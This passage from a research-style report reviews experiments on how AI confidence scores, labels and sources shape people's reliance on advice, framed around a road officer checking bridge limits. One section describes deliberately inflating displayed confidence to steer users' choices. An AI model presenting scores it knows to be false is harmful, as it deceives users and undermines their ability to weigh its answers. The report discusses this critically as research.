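and otherwise it is zero. The score itself doesn't appear in the formula. A score of 92% on answers that are right 88% of the time is off by only 4 points but costs 0.2 hours per answer. A score of 50% on answers that are right 85% of the time is off by 35 points and costs nothing. ECE counts the second error as almost nine times worse than the first. A designer who knows roughly what checks and mistakes cost should therefore also count how many held-out answers fall on the wrong side of the break-even point. That count changes with the stakes. If a wrong answer costs only five hours, the break-even point is 80%, and showing 85% for answers that are right 97% of the time does no harm.

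Overconfidence can also waste much more time than underconfidence. A score that is too low wastes at most the one hour spent checking, while a score that is too high can waste up to nine hours more than checking would have taken. This holds only if the officer responds to a low score by checking. In most experiments, participants who reject the advice can only fall back on their own guess.

### Scores 10 points too high or too low

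Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, ran two online experiments with 126 people each. Participants judged whether a photo came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave a first answer, saw an adviser's answer with its confidence shown as a percentage and a colored bar, and then gave a final answer. The adviser was a script that was right 70% of the time for everyone. Its confidence scores averaged 60%, 70% and 80% for three groups of 42 people, and individual scores varied by up to 15 points around each average. People without help got 65.1% of the photos right.

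After ten practice photos, participants answered questions about how much they trusted the adviser. Then they judged 30 more photos without learning which answers were right. In the second experiment, participants also got a warning and feedback during the practice photos.

| Average score | Warning and feedback | Advice adopted | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
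| 60% | No | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 |
| 70% | No | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 |
| 80% | No | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 |
| 60% | Yes | 44.9% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 |
| 70% | Yes | 58.8% | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 |
| 80% | Yes | 46.1% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 |

Without a warning, overstated scores increased over-reliance, which the paper measures as "misuse", and understated scores increased under-reliance, measured as "disuse". Either error lowered participants' accuracy by about 5 points, which is around 40% of the benefit of having an adviser.

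The differences between groups are more informative than the percentages. Li and colleagues describe misuse as a share of tasks, but the adviser was wrong on only 30% of tasks, so a misuse rate of 41.3% must be a share of some smaller set. The disuse rates probably include cases where correct advice matched the participant's first answer, so there was no reason to switch. People got about 35% of the photos wrong on their own, so if they had rejected 73% of the advice that could have corrected them, their accuracy couldn't have risen by 11.9 points.

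Few participants noticed anything wrong with the scores, and most thought they were about right. When asked whether the adviser was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, only 28.6% of the group with understated scores and 26.2% of the group with overstated scores answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

They had little chance of finding out, since they could only compare the adviser's answers with their own. Even with feedback, ten answers would not have been enough, because an accuracy measured on ten answers has a standard error of about 14 points and the scores were off by 10 points. Similarly, an officer who uses the tool a few times a week usually can't detect an error of this size from experience, although the designer can detect it with a held-out set.

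### Warning readers about the error

Before the practice photos in the second experiment, participants read that their adviser was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, along with an explanation of the term. They had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and tick a box to confirm that they had understood. After each practice photo, they learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end they learned how accurate they and the adviser had been.

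The share of participants who described the scores correctly rose to 76.2% in the group with understated scores and 73.8% in the group with overstated ones. Participants had just read the right answer, so this tests memory more than detection, and about a quarter of them still got it wrong.

The warning didn't significantly improve accuracy. The gain rose from 7.2 to 8.0 points with overstated scores and from 6.5 to 7.0 with understated ones. People who knew that the scores were too high accepted less wrong advice, but they also rejected more right advice. They rated their trust in the adviser's answers at 4.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.2 without the warning. Trust also fell in the group with understated scores, from 5.0 to 4.4, although the warning gave those people a reason to trust the answers more. Li and colleagues suggest that people treat miscalibrated confidence as a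 flaw in the adviser as a whole, much as they might judge an arrogant or timid colleague.

The wording of the warning may have contributed. It gave the direction of the error but not its size, and its example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice the real one. A participant who subtracted 20 points from an average score of 80% would have reached the 60% that the underconfident adviser displayed, and the warned group did behave much like people with that adviser. But overcorrection can't explain why people with the underconfident adviser did not adopt significantly more of its advice after the warning, whereas distrust accounts for both results.

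The warning and the feedback came together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Feedback alone probably didn't cause the distrust, because people with the calibrated adviser got the same feedback and their trust hardly changed.

Li and colleagues still recommend telling people when scores are miscalibrated, although they regard calibrated scores as the real solution. For the officer, the case for a warning is stronger than it looks from the accuracy figures, because an officer who rejects a right answer usually spends an hour checking it rather than settling for a worse guess. But a designer who knows the size of the error can correct the score before displaying it, so that readers don't have to. None of the warnings in these experiments gave the size of the error, as in "these scores are about 10 points too high". Such a warning would be worth testing for cases where the designer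 can't change the display.

### Labels that match or contradict the answer

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), report a much larger effect. They asked 184 people to solve 20 difficult logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered first, then saw advice labeled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. A script produced the advice, which was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot, people working alone got about 26% right.

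The experimenters used "calibrated" in an unusual sense, for advice that was right and had a high confidence label or was wrong and had a low one. They called the advice "miscalibrated" if the label was high on a wrong answer or low on a right one. Accuracy rose by 20 points (95% interval 18 to 23) on the 8 puzzles with calibrated advice and by 2 points (0 to 4) on the 7 with miscalibrated advice. The other 5 puzzles had a medium label.

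By this definition, even a perfectly calibrated score of 80% is miscalibrated on the one answer in five that is wrong. The experiment's distinction is closer to discrimination, which is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Every right answer had a higher label than every wrong one on the 8 calibrated puzzles (an AUC of 1), and the order was reversed on the 7 miscalibrated puzzles (an AUC of 0). Real scores lie between these extremes, and recalibrating one wouldn't produce a gain of 18 points.

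The experiment by Fregosi and colleagues shows how strongly a confidence label can affect whether people follow advice. People whose first answer was right switched to match wrong advice 0.46 times as often as they kept their answer when the advice had a high label, and 0.14 times as often when it had a low one. People whose first answer was wrong rejected right advice about half as often as they accepted it when it had a high label. When it had a low label, they rejected it about six times as often as they accepted it, so the label led most of them to ignore help they needed.

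The paper breaks these results down by calibration and then by level of confidence, but the two breakdowns cover nearly the same events. Both give 0.46 because wrong advice with a high confidence label is miscalibrated by definition. The simplest interpretation is that participants followed advice labeled high confidence and disregarded advice labeled low confidence, whether or not it was right.

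Misleading labels might do more damage to readers who know more than these participants, whose first answers were mostly wrong. Bad advice often replaced one wrong answer with another, which left their accuracy unchanged. The exact gains depend on which puzzles had which labels, because everyone saw the same puzzles, advice and labels in the same order. The intervals are narrow because of the number of participants, and they don't account for the small number of puzzles. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that differences between puzzles could have affected the results.

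People also rated advice as more useful when it had a high label, giving it 2.48 on average on a four-point scale, compared with 1.87 for advice with a low label. The difference between the calibrated and miscalibrated puzzles was much smaller (2.21 against 2.09), so a designer who relied on these ratings would be tempted to raise every score.

### When overstated confidence helped

Raising the scores can improve people's answers. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) describes a way to choose how far to raise them. Participants answered two-option questions, such as which of two periods a painting came from, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or which of two income levels a person had. They marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice as a marker on the same slider, and could then move their own marker.

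The advice was the average answer of an earlier group who had worked without help. It was about 80% accurate and roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074. Participants knew how accurate it was overall but got no feedback on individual questions. Depending on the task, they moved their slider in only 35% to 56% of cases, and they often ignored advice that was more accurate than they were.

The researchers used these data to train a model of the readers. One part predicted whether a person would respond to the advice at all, and the other how far the person would move. They then looked for the displayed score that would lead to the best final answers according to this model. If $c$ is the original confidence in the recommended answer, the displayed score is

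$$c'=\sigma\bigl(\alpha\,\text{logit}(c)+\beta\bigr),\qquad \alpha,\beta\ge 0$$

This is the formula for Platt scaling, but Vodrahalli and colleagues chose the two numbers to improve readers' final answers rather than to make the score accurate. The best $\beta$ was large, so even a barely favored answer got a high score.

Fifty new participants per task in the United States saw either the original or the raised scores, assigned at random. With the raised scores, accuracy and confidence in the right answer improved on nearly all four tasks. In another test in the United Kingdom, accuracy was 8.5 points higher on paintings and 1.7 points higher on city photos. Those figures are rough because only about 25 people saw each version of a task, but the improvement in accuracy across both countries was statistically significant ($p=0.009$).

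Raised scores help because they get more people to respond to advice, and responding to good advice usually improves an answer. This only works if the adviser is more accurate than the reader. Suppose that on questions with two options, a reader is right 70% of the time and an adviser 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 38% of questions, and the adviser is right in 63% of those disagreements. Every 100 additional switches to the adviser's answer then produce a net gain of 26 right answers. If the adviser is right only 60% of the time, it is right in 39% of disagreements, and 100 additional switches produce a net loss of 22 right answers.

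The adviser's advantage over people probably explains much of the conflict between the test of raised scores and the results of Li and colleagues. Both teams used photos of American cities. In the test of raised scores, the advice on city photos was 87% accurate, and people in the earlier data had got 71% right before seeing advice. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the adviser was right 70% of the time and people 65%, so people had much less to gain from following it more often. The overstated scores there seem to have persuaded people to accept more wrong advice without getting them to accept more correct advice. Misuse was 13 points higher than with calibrated scores, while disuse was almost the same.

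The officer can also run a reliable check, which none of these participants could do. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, chosen here for illustration, an answer that is right 80% of the time would have a displayed score of 92%. A participant who could only guess would do well to follow that answer. The officer, whose break-even point is 90%, would skip the check and lose an extra hour on average. Overstated confidence can help people who would otherwise make a worse guess, but it does harm when it leads them to skip a reliable check.

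Another objection is that the displayed number is false. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead people and say it is not suitable for practical use. They offer it as evidence that developers should consider how people respond to a score as well as how accurate it is. Li and colleagues add that a company with an interest in the outcome could use the same technique to steer people into choices that harm them. In daily use, officers also need to compare the score with a break-even point that changes with the stakes, and they can't do that if a displayed 92% means 80%.

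The experiment also doesn't show how long the benefit would last. Participants had no way to discover that the scores were too high, and Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't study how people adapt over time.

### Trust after confident errors

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game to study how user trust changes over time. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence score from a simulated system. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and immediately learned the result.

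In the normal mode, the system was right 70% of the time, with confidence scores between 45% and 85% on right answers and between 20% and 55% on wrong ones. One group saw only normal answers. Another saw ten normal answers, then five wrong ones with scores of 70% to 100%, then 45 normal ones. Over the game, the group that saw only normal answers bet 7 cents on average and judged 89% of answers correctly, while the group that also saw the confident errors bet 5 cents and judged 78% correctly.

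A third group instead saw five right answers with scores of 10% to 40%. This lowered their bets less than the confident errors did but reduced their earnings nearly as much, so trust and performance can change by quite different amounts. People earned 4.2 cents per question after seeing these answers, compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 in the group that had seen only normal answers.

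A second experiment varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 (cents) | Average bet after question 40 | Judged correctly up to question 40 | Judged correctly after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 72% | 84% |

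A single error had no statistically significant effect on bets, and five errors had about as much effect as nine. Late in the game, people who had seen five errors were again almost as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who had seen none, but they still bet about 1.5 cents less. Five errors lowered judgment by 11 points in the first experiment and by much less in the second, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

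Some of this caution is reasonable. After 15 questions, the typical participant in the five-error group had seen the system get fewer than half right, with its highest scores on wrong answers, and couldn't have known that the bad stretch was over. Telling participants that a fault had occurred and ended might have shortened the recovery, but the experiment didn't test this.

Dhuliawala and colleagues call the normal scores calibrated, but they averaged about 57% for a system that was right 70% of the time. The scores did separate right answers from wrong ones unusually well. Any score above 55% meant a right answer and any score below 45% a wrong one, which gives an AUC of about 0.96. The confident errors broke a rule that had worked almost perfectly until then. Readers of a noisier score would be used to occasional confident mistakes and might react less.

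Distrust also spreads between topics. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, participants lowered their bets by 0.94 cents on the affected topic and by 0.53 cents on the other. After several confident mistakes about bridges, officers may also doubt the tool's answers about fuel, even if those are as good as before. Reporting reliability by topic might limit this spread.

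Dhuliawala and colleagues argue that their results don't contradict those of Vodrahalli and colleagues, who didn't look at effects over time. Both can be true, since raising all the scores also raises those on wrong answers, which readers see as confident errors once they learn the truth. Whether the early gain outlasts the loss of trust would depend on how often readers discover such errors. The game's participants learned the truth within seconds, but the officer may not learn it until the convoy reaches the bridge, or may never learn it if an engineer changes the route without saying so. Officers who get no feedback are likely to keep relying on the scores, as the unwarned participants did with the city photos.

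There is little evidence on how to repair trust once readers discover an error. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) compared ways of correcting a social chatbot's mistake and reported that the chatbot kept its credibility only when it made the correction itself, not when a web page or an expert chatbot did. Participants saw the admission as honest, though some didn't fully regain their earlier trust. The study concerned mistakes in general, not displayed confidence, but it suggests putting a notice about faulty scores inside the tool and not only in a separate bulletin. The designer should fix bad scores before trying to restore trust in them.

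### Simulated advisers and real model text

None of the four experiments on displayed confidence in this section used text from a language model.

| Experiment | Source of the advice | What readers saw | What "calibrated" meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Scripted answers | Percentage and colored bar | Average score equal to accuracy |
| Fregosi and colleagues | Scripted answers | High, medium or low label | High label if right, low label if wrong |
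| Vodrahalli and colleagues | Average of other people's answers | Marker on a slider | ECE of 0.074 |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | Answers right or wrong at random | Percentage | Higher scores on right answers |

Scripts let the experimenters change the score while keeping the answers the same, which is difficult with a real model. They also leave out the fluent explanation that usually comes with a language model's answer. Steyvers and colleagues used real model text and Rathi and colleagues used real certainty phrases, but neither team put a deliberately wrong numerical score beside a complete model answer.

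A low score might therefore affect the officer less than it affected people who saw only a city name and a percentage, because the officer also reads text that could be persuasive. A high score might also add less, since the text has already persuaded the reader. The general finding that people follow higher scores more often probably holds for language models too, given how readers respond to certainty in the wording. The size of the effect is unknown, but a designer can measure it by showing officers the same model answers with raw scores, corrected scores and no scores, and recording which answers they check.

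## When an accurate score still does not help

A successful correction should lead officers to trust the tool more on answers that are more likely to be right, but that alone doesn't make their decisions better. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment in which 72 people guessed from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. People were right about 65% of the time on their own, and the AI that advised them was right 75% of the time. When participants saw a well-calibrated score, they followed the AI more often at high scores and less often at low ones, but their final answers were no more accurate than without the score.

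### Errors on the same cases

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suggest that the people and the AI had trouble with the same cases. Suppose an AI scores 50 answers at 95% and another 50 at 55%, and both scores are perfectly calibrated. Two readers working on their own each get 65% of the questions right, but not the same ones.

| | AI | Reader A alone | Reader B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, answers scored 95% | 95% | 85% | 45% |
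| Right, answers scored 55% | 55% | 45% | 85% |
| Right overall | 75% | 65% | 65% |
| Right overall, own judgment at low scores | | 70% | 90% |

Both readers accept the AI's answer when its score is 95% and use their own judgment when it is 55%. This raises Reader B's accuracy to 90%. Reader A's accuracy is 70%, lower than the 75% from accepting every answer, because the questions that are hard for the AI are even harder for Reader A. An accurate score helps only if, at some scores, the reader or the reader's check is more accurate than the AI.

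The engineers' greater knowledge of bridges may not protect the officer from this problem. If the tool took a load limit from an outdated survey and the engineers look it up in the same survey, they will confirm the error. The designer should find out where the tool and the engineers each get their information.

### When a less accurate adviser is more useful

Li and Steyvers calculate how much a score can help when the reader's errors are unrelated to the AI's. In the simplest version of their model, the AI is right with probability $a$, and the reader is right with probability $h$ on every question, whatever the AI's score. The reader also knows what share of the AI's answers is right at each score. The reader does best by keeping their own answer when that share is below $h$ and taking the AI's answer when it is above $h$. The switch point is the score at which the share equals $h$.

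Li and Steyvers assume that the logits of the scores on right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions with the same spread, whose means are $d$ standard deviations apart. The AUC is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. The reader's final accuracy is

$$a\,[1-\Phi(r)]+h\,\bigl[a\,\Phi(r)+(1-a)\,\Phi(r+d)\bigr],\qquad r=\frac{\text{logit}(h)-\text{logit}(a)}{d}-\frac{d}{2}$$

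The first term covers right answers that score above the switch point, which the reader accepts. The second covers all answers that score below it, where the reader uses their own answer instead and is right with probability $h$. Calibration doesn't appear in the formula because this reader already knows what each score means.

The extreme cases are easier to follow. If the score separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, the reader accepts every right answer and relies on their own judgment for the rest, for an accuracy of $a+(1-a)h$. If the score is useless, the reader can do no better than the larger of $a$ and $h$. An adviser with accuracy $a_1$ and a perfect score therefore beats a more accurate one with accuracy $a_2$ and a useless score when

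$$a_1+(1-a_1)h>\max(a_2,h)$$

If the reader is right 55% of the time and the second adviser is right 66% of the time, the first adviser needs to be right only about 25% of the time. If the reader is almost never right, the condition becomes $a_1>a_2$, so only the advisers' accuracy matters. Li and Steyvers find the same limit in the full model, since a reader with nothing to contribute should always take the AI's answer.

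They tested the model on 110 people in the United States. Participants watched a three-second animation of dots in four colors, named the most common color and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence score, could change their own answer, and learned the correct answer. Each person did this 100 times with one of five simulated advisers. The last column gives the formula's value for a reader who is right 55% of the time, the participants' average.

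| AI accuracy | AUC of score | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

The adviser with 55% accuracy helped people more than three of the four advisers with 66% accuracy did, and all three differences were statistically significant after adjusting for people's first answers. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing between two models for the officer's tool.

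The large gains came from a score with an AUC of 0.99, far better than the 0.75 to 0.78 that Steyvers and colleagues measured for language models. When the AUC was 0.76, people did only 2 points better than with a useless score, and with about 22 people per group, that difference has a standard error of about 2 points. Participants also learned the right answer after every round, so they could work out what the scores meant, which officers usually can't do.

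Some scores are even worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports token-probability scores for GPT-4.1 on a piece-placement puzzle. The scores averaged 97%, but only 53% of the placements were right, and the AUC was 0.644. A correction that preserved the scores' ranking could remove nearly all of the calibration error. Even with the corrected scores, the formula gives a reader who is right 55% of the time an accuracy of at most 59%.

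A reader's own confidence can also be good or bad at separating right answers from wrong ones. An earlier paper on the same model, *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found on image-classification data that joint decisions can improve when either the AI's confidence or the person's does this better.

### A calibrated score that misleads a rational reader

Readers who know something about the subject have to combine the score with their own confidence, and this can be impossible to do well even when the score is calibrated. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove this for yes-or-no questions in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They call a reader rational if more confidence, whether the reader's own or the AI's, never makes the reader less willing to act. They show that in some cases every rational reader will do worse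 than someone who ignores this rule, even though the score is perfectly calibrated and the reader's own confidence is a sensible guide.

Suppose the tool predicts that each of 600 bridges will carry the transporter. Before seeing each score, the officer notes whether they feel sure or unsure that the bridge will hold. A wrong answer again loses five hours, so the break-even point is 80%.

| | Score 70% | Score 90% |
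|---|---|---|
| Officer unsure | 95 of 100 right | 66 of 100 right |
| Officer sure | 45 of 100 right | 294 of 300 right |

The score is calibrated, since 140 of the 200 answers scored 70% are right, as are 360 of the 400 answers scored 90%. The officer's confidence is also informative. The answers are right 85% of the time when the officer is sure and 81% of the time when the officer is unsure.

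This pattern could arise if the tool gives low scores to bridges with few records. Many of these are small farm bridges that look flimsy but were built for heavy machinery. Others look solid but have a recent report of damage.

The plan that takes the least time is to skip the check in the two groups that are right more than 80% of the time. It takes 255 hours, 200 for checking and 55 for rerouting. But for answers scored 70%, the officer would then have to check when sure and skip the check when unsure. An unsure officer would also check answers scored 90% but not those scored 70%. No sensible person would do this without seeing the table. The best a rational officer can do is skip the check only when sure and the score is 90%, which takes 330 hours. An officer who goes by the score alone spends 400.

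Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score aligned with the reader if the chance of a yes never falls when the reader's confidence and the score both rise or stay the same:

$$P(\text{yes}\mid h,c)\le P(\text{yes}\mid h',c')\quad\text{whenever } h\le h' \text{ and } c\le c'$$

Here $h$ is the reader's confidence and $c$ is the AI's score. In the table, the probability falls from 95% to 66% along the top row and from 95% to 45% down the first column. If a score is perfectly aligned, at least one of the best possible decision rules is rational. If it is slightly misaligned, a rational reader loses at most a correspondingly small amount.

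A developer can achieve alignment by calibrating the score separately for each level of the reader's confidence. A score of $c$ then means a probability of $c$ at every level, so a higher score always means a higher probability. In the example, the officer would enter a confidence level first, and the tool would then display 95% or 66% to an unsure officer and 45% or 98% to a sure one. An officer who compares these numbers with the break-even point loses only 255 hours. Ordinary recalibration would not have changed the original scores, because 70% and 90% were already correct on average.

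After this correction, the displayed number already reflects the officer's confidence, so an officer who lowers it again because of their own doubts will count those doubts twice.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for misalignment in real decisions by analyzing 15,063 answers from 471 people on the four tasks from Vodrahalli and colleagues' study of raised scores. The city-photo task had only one small violation, and it was the only task on which people with advice did better than the AI alone. The income-guessing task had the worst violation, a fall of 30 points. These results fit the theory, but the four tasks can differ in many other ways, and the data can't show what would happen if a designer improved the alignment on one of them.

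### Testing alignment with a card game

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people for a 24-round card game in order to vary alignment within one task. In each round, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, and the game picked one card from the pile at random. Players said how likely the card was to be red and guessed its color. They then saw the AI's probability that it was red, could revise their guess, and won or lost a point.

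The AI's score was calibrated by design. For each score, half the piles had more red cards than the score implied and half had fewer. The experimenters varied the alignment by choosing which 21 cards to show. One group saw fair samples. Another saw samples that exaggerated the difference between the pile and the score, with extra red cards when the pile was redder than the score implied. A third saw misleading samples, with extra black cards when the pile was redder. Among piles with the same score, players in this third group were therefore often less confident of red when red was more likely.

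A fourth group saw the same kind of misleading samples but with a corrected score. The experimenters based the correction on rounds played by 302 other people. They divided players' confidence into four levels and the AI's score into five bins within each level, then displayed the average share of red cards for each of the 20 combinations.

| Cards shown | Largest alignment error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
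| Fair sample | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Exaggerated sample | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Misleading sample | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Misleading sample, corrected score | 0.12 | 0.033 |

The alignment error is the largest drop in the probability of red when neither the player's confidence nor the score decreases. The group with the worst alignment had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the two better-aligned groups, so a designer who looked only at ECE would have missed the misalignment.

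The best guess in each round was the pile's majority color. When players first guessed another color, those in the fair and exaggerated groups switched to the majority color at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the misleading group. The corrected score improved final guesses by only about 2 points. The evidence for this gain was strong in rounds where the first guess was already the best one and weak in the others.

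The 2-point difference is a better guide to what a designer can achieve than the 15-point gap, because it compares groups that saw the same kind of cards and differed only in the score shown, while the 15-point gap compares groups that saw different cards. Players in the misleading group disagreed with the AI less often, so they had fewer chances to benefit from its advice, as in the earlier problem of shared errors. The highest accuracy a rational player could reach hardly differed between the groups, so the limit proved in 2023 can't explain the 15-point gap. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger benefit from finer bins or more data.

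Collecting more data for the officer's tool would take a lot of work. The experimenters knew the exact share of red cards in each pile, but the designer knows only whether each answer was right. With 200 labelled answers for each of 20 displayed numbers, the correction would need 4,000 answers, each with an officer's confidence recorded beforehand. That is hard to justify for 2 points, unless a test with officers finds large violations.

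Alignment may matter more to people who use a tool for a long time. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, study how quickly a reader could learn the best rule from experience. With four levels of confidence and 13 possible scores, as in the card game, the reader must learn the right action for 52 combinations. If the score is aligned, the reader needs to learn only four thresholds, one for each level of confidence. Over $T$ decisions, the loss from learning can be at least of order $\sqrt{52\,T}$ without alignment, but is at most of order $\sqrt{4\,T\log T}$ with it.

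In simulations on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks, algorithms that looked for thresholds lost less than one that learned each combination separately, except on the income-guessing task. The algorithms saw the true outcome after every decision, and the simulations did not test people.

### How readers respond to a correct number

A score that is right for every reader still helps only if readers treat it as a probability. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that people's decisions improved when the researchers adjusted an already calibrated model using prospect theory, which describes how people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. But an officer can't compare the adjusted score with a break-even point, as is also true of deliberately raised scores.

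A calibrated score may also fail to improve readers' own judgment. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were cancerous, practiced with an AI that was 94% accurate, and then worked without it. During practice, one group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy, another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the AI's verdicts. Accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points in every group, but only the group that saw the cautious scores became better calibrated. Their expected calibration error fell by 0.046.

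A likely reason is that a well-calibrated and very accurate AI nearly always gives scores close to 0% or 100%, so overconfident novices rarely see an uncertain one. Officers who sometimes have to work without the tool may therefore learn little about uncertainty from accurate scores.

### A three-way test before release

A score can pass every test on the held-out set and still fail for any of these reasons, so the designer has to test it with officers. The simplest test randomly assigns them to three groups that work on the same questions. The first group works without the tool, the second sees the tool's answers, and the third sees the same answers with the corrected score. Comparing the second group with the first shows whether the answers help, and comparing the third with the second shows whether the score adds anything. Without the second group, the designer could mistake a benefit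 of the answers for a benefit of the score.

The designer should count what officers do with right and wrong answers separately. Let $a$ be the share of the tool's answers that are right in normal use, $q$ the share of right answers that officers check, and $w$ the share of wrong answers that they use unchecked. If a check takes $C$ hours and always finds an error, and using a wrong answer loses $L$ hours, the average cost per answer is

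$$C\,\bigl[a\,q+(1-a)(1-w)\bigr]+L\,(1-a)\,w$$

The following table shows some possible results for a tool that is right 80% of the time, with $C=1$. Officers without the tool spend an hour with the engineers on every question.

| Group | Right answers checked | Wrong answers used | Hours per answer, $L=5$ | Hours per answer, $L=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | | | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answer only | 40% | 50% | 0.92 | 1.42 |
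| Answer and score, result 1 | 20% | 70% | 0.92 | 1.62 |
| Answer and score, result 2 | 20% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.90 |

In result 1, the score makes officers more confident in right and wrong answers alike. When an error loses five hours, the average time lost doesn't change, so a designer who looked only at the average would think that the score had no effect. When an error loses ten hours, the score increases the average time lost, and officers would do better with no tool at all. In result 2, officers check fewer right answers and use fewer wrong ones, as they should when a score distinguishes between the two.

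The test should contain the same share of wrong answers as normal use, because adding extra ones breaks the calibration of the score. If the tool is normally right 80% of the time and the designer makes half of the test answers wrong, only 50% of the answers scored 80% will be right, and officers who get feedback will learn to distrust a good score. Wrong answers are scarce in the normal mix, so the designer should recruit more officers to get enough judgments of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of wrong answers that officers use, each group needs about 385 judgments of wrong answers. If each officer sees 40 answers, 8 of them wrong, each group needs about 50 officers, and somewhat more because one officer's judgments tend to be alike. The wrong answers should come from a large pool, so that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual bridges.

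The designer can measure how often wrong advice changes a right answer by having officers answer before they see the advice, as Fregosi and colleagues did. This should happen in a separate session, because committing to an answer first could make officers more careful than usual, and in the main test the second and third groups should use the tool as they would at work.

If the score doesn't help, the designer can look for the reason in the answers of the first group, which never saw the score. The designer still knows the tool's score for every question. One possible reason is that the engineers and the tool are wrong about the same bridges. To check this, the designer needs the true load limits from a better source than the engineers' usual records, such as a new inspection.

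The first group should also state, before looking anything up, how confident they are that each bridge will hold. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez recommend collecting such data to measure alignment. The designer can use these data to fill in a table like the one for the 600 bridges and see whether the officers' doubts conflict with the tool's scores.

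## Choosing between numbers, words, highlights and sources

A designer with a corrected score of 85% for the answer about the bridges can display it as a percentage, a "high confidence" label or the word "probably". The designer can also highlight the doubtful words, or omit the score and show the survey that gives the load limit. People have clear preferences among these forms, but the designer needs to know which answers officers check and which they accept when shown each form.

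### What readers take "confidence" to mean

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) asked eight regular chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, what they thought several designs for a confidence display meant. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One said that high confidence meant the system had "double-checked", so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

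If the tool's answer covers six bridges, an officer could read "85% confident" as a guarantee that about five of the six load limits are right. An officer who thinks the tool has already checked the answer will skip the check, however serious a mistake would be. Recalibration can't fix either misunderstanding, because neither is about the number itself. Both might be fixed by wording such as "about 85 of 100 answers with this score are right; nobody has checked this one". Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, so the designer should ask a few officers to explain the display in their own words before testing anything else.

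Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, although some found percentages vague without an explanation of how the system had calculated them. The team also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. In that survey, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice, and 59% said so for everyday information. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways they checked its answers. They more often searched online or looked at the sources.

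### Labels, percentages and sources compared

Warren and colleagues then ran the largest experiment on the form of the display, with 5,151 US adults. Each person studied one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right for some people and wrong for others. Below it was one of the following:

- nothing;
- a small label saying high or low confidence;
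- the same information in a more prominent bubble;
- a percentage (85% or 30%);
- icons showing the sources;
- source icons, with a sentence in the answer expressing high or low confidence.

Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and rated it again. The table gives the main differences as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

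| Comparison | Rating | $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Label higher than percentage | Trust, before learning the truth | 0.13 |
| Sources higher than percentage | Trust, before learning the truth | 0.16 |
| Sources higher than bubble | Overall impression, before learning the truth | 0.20 |
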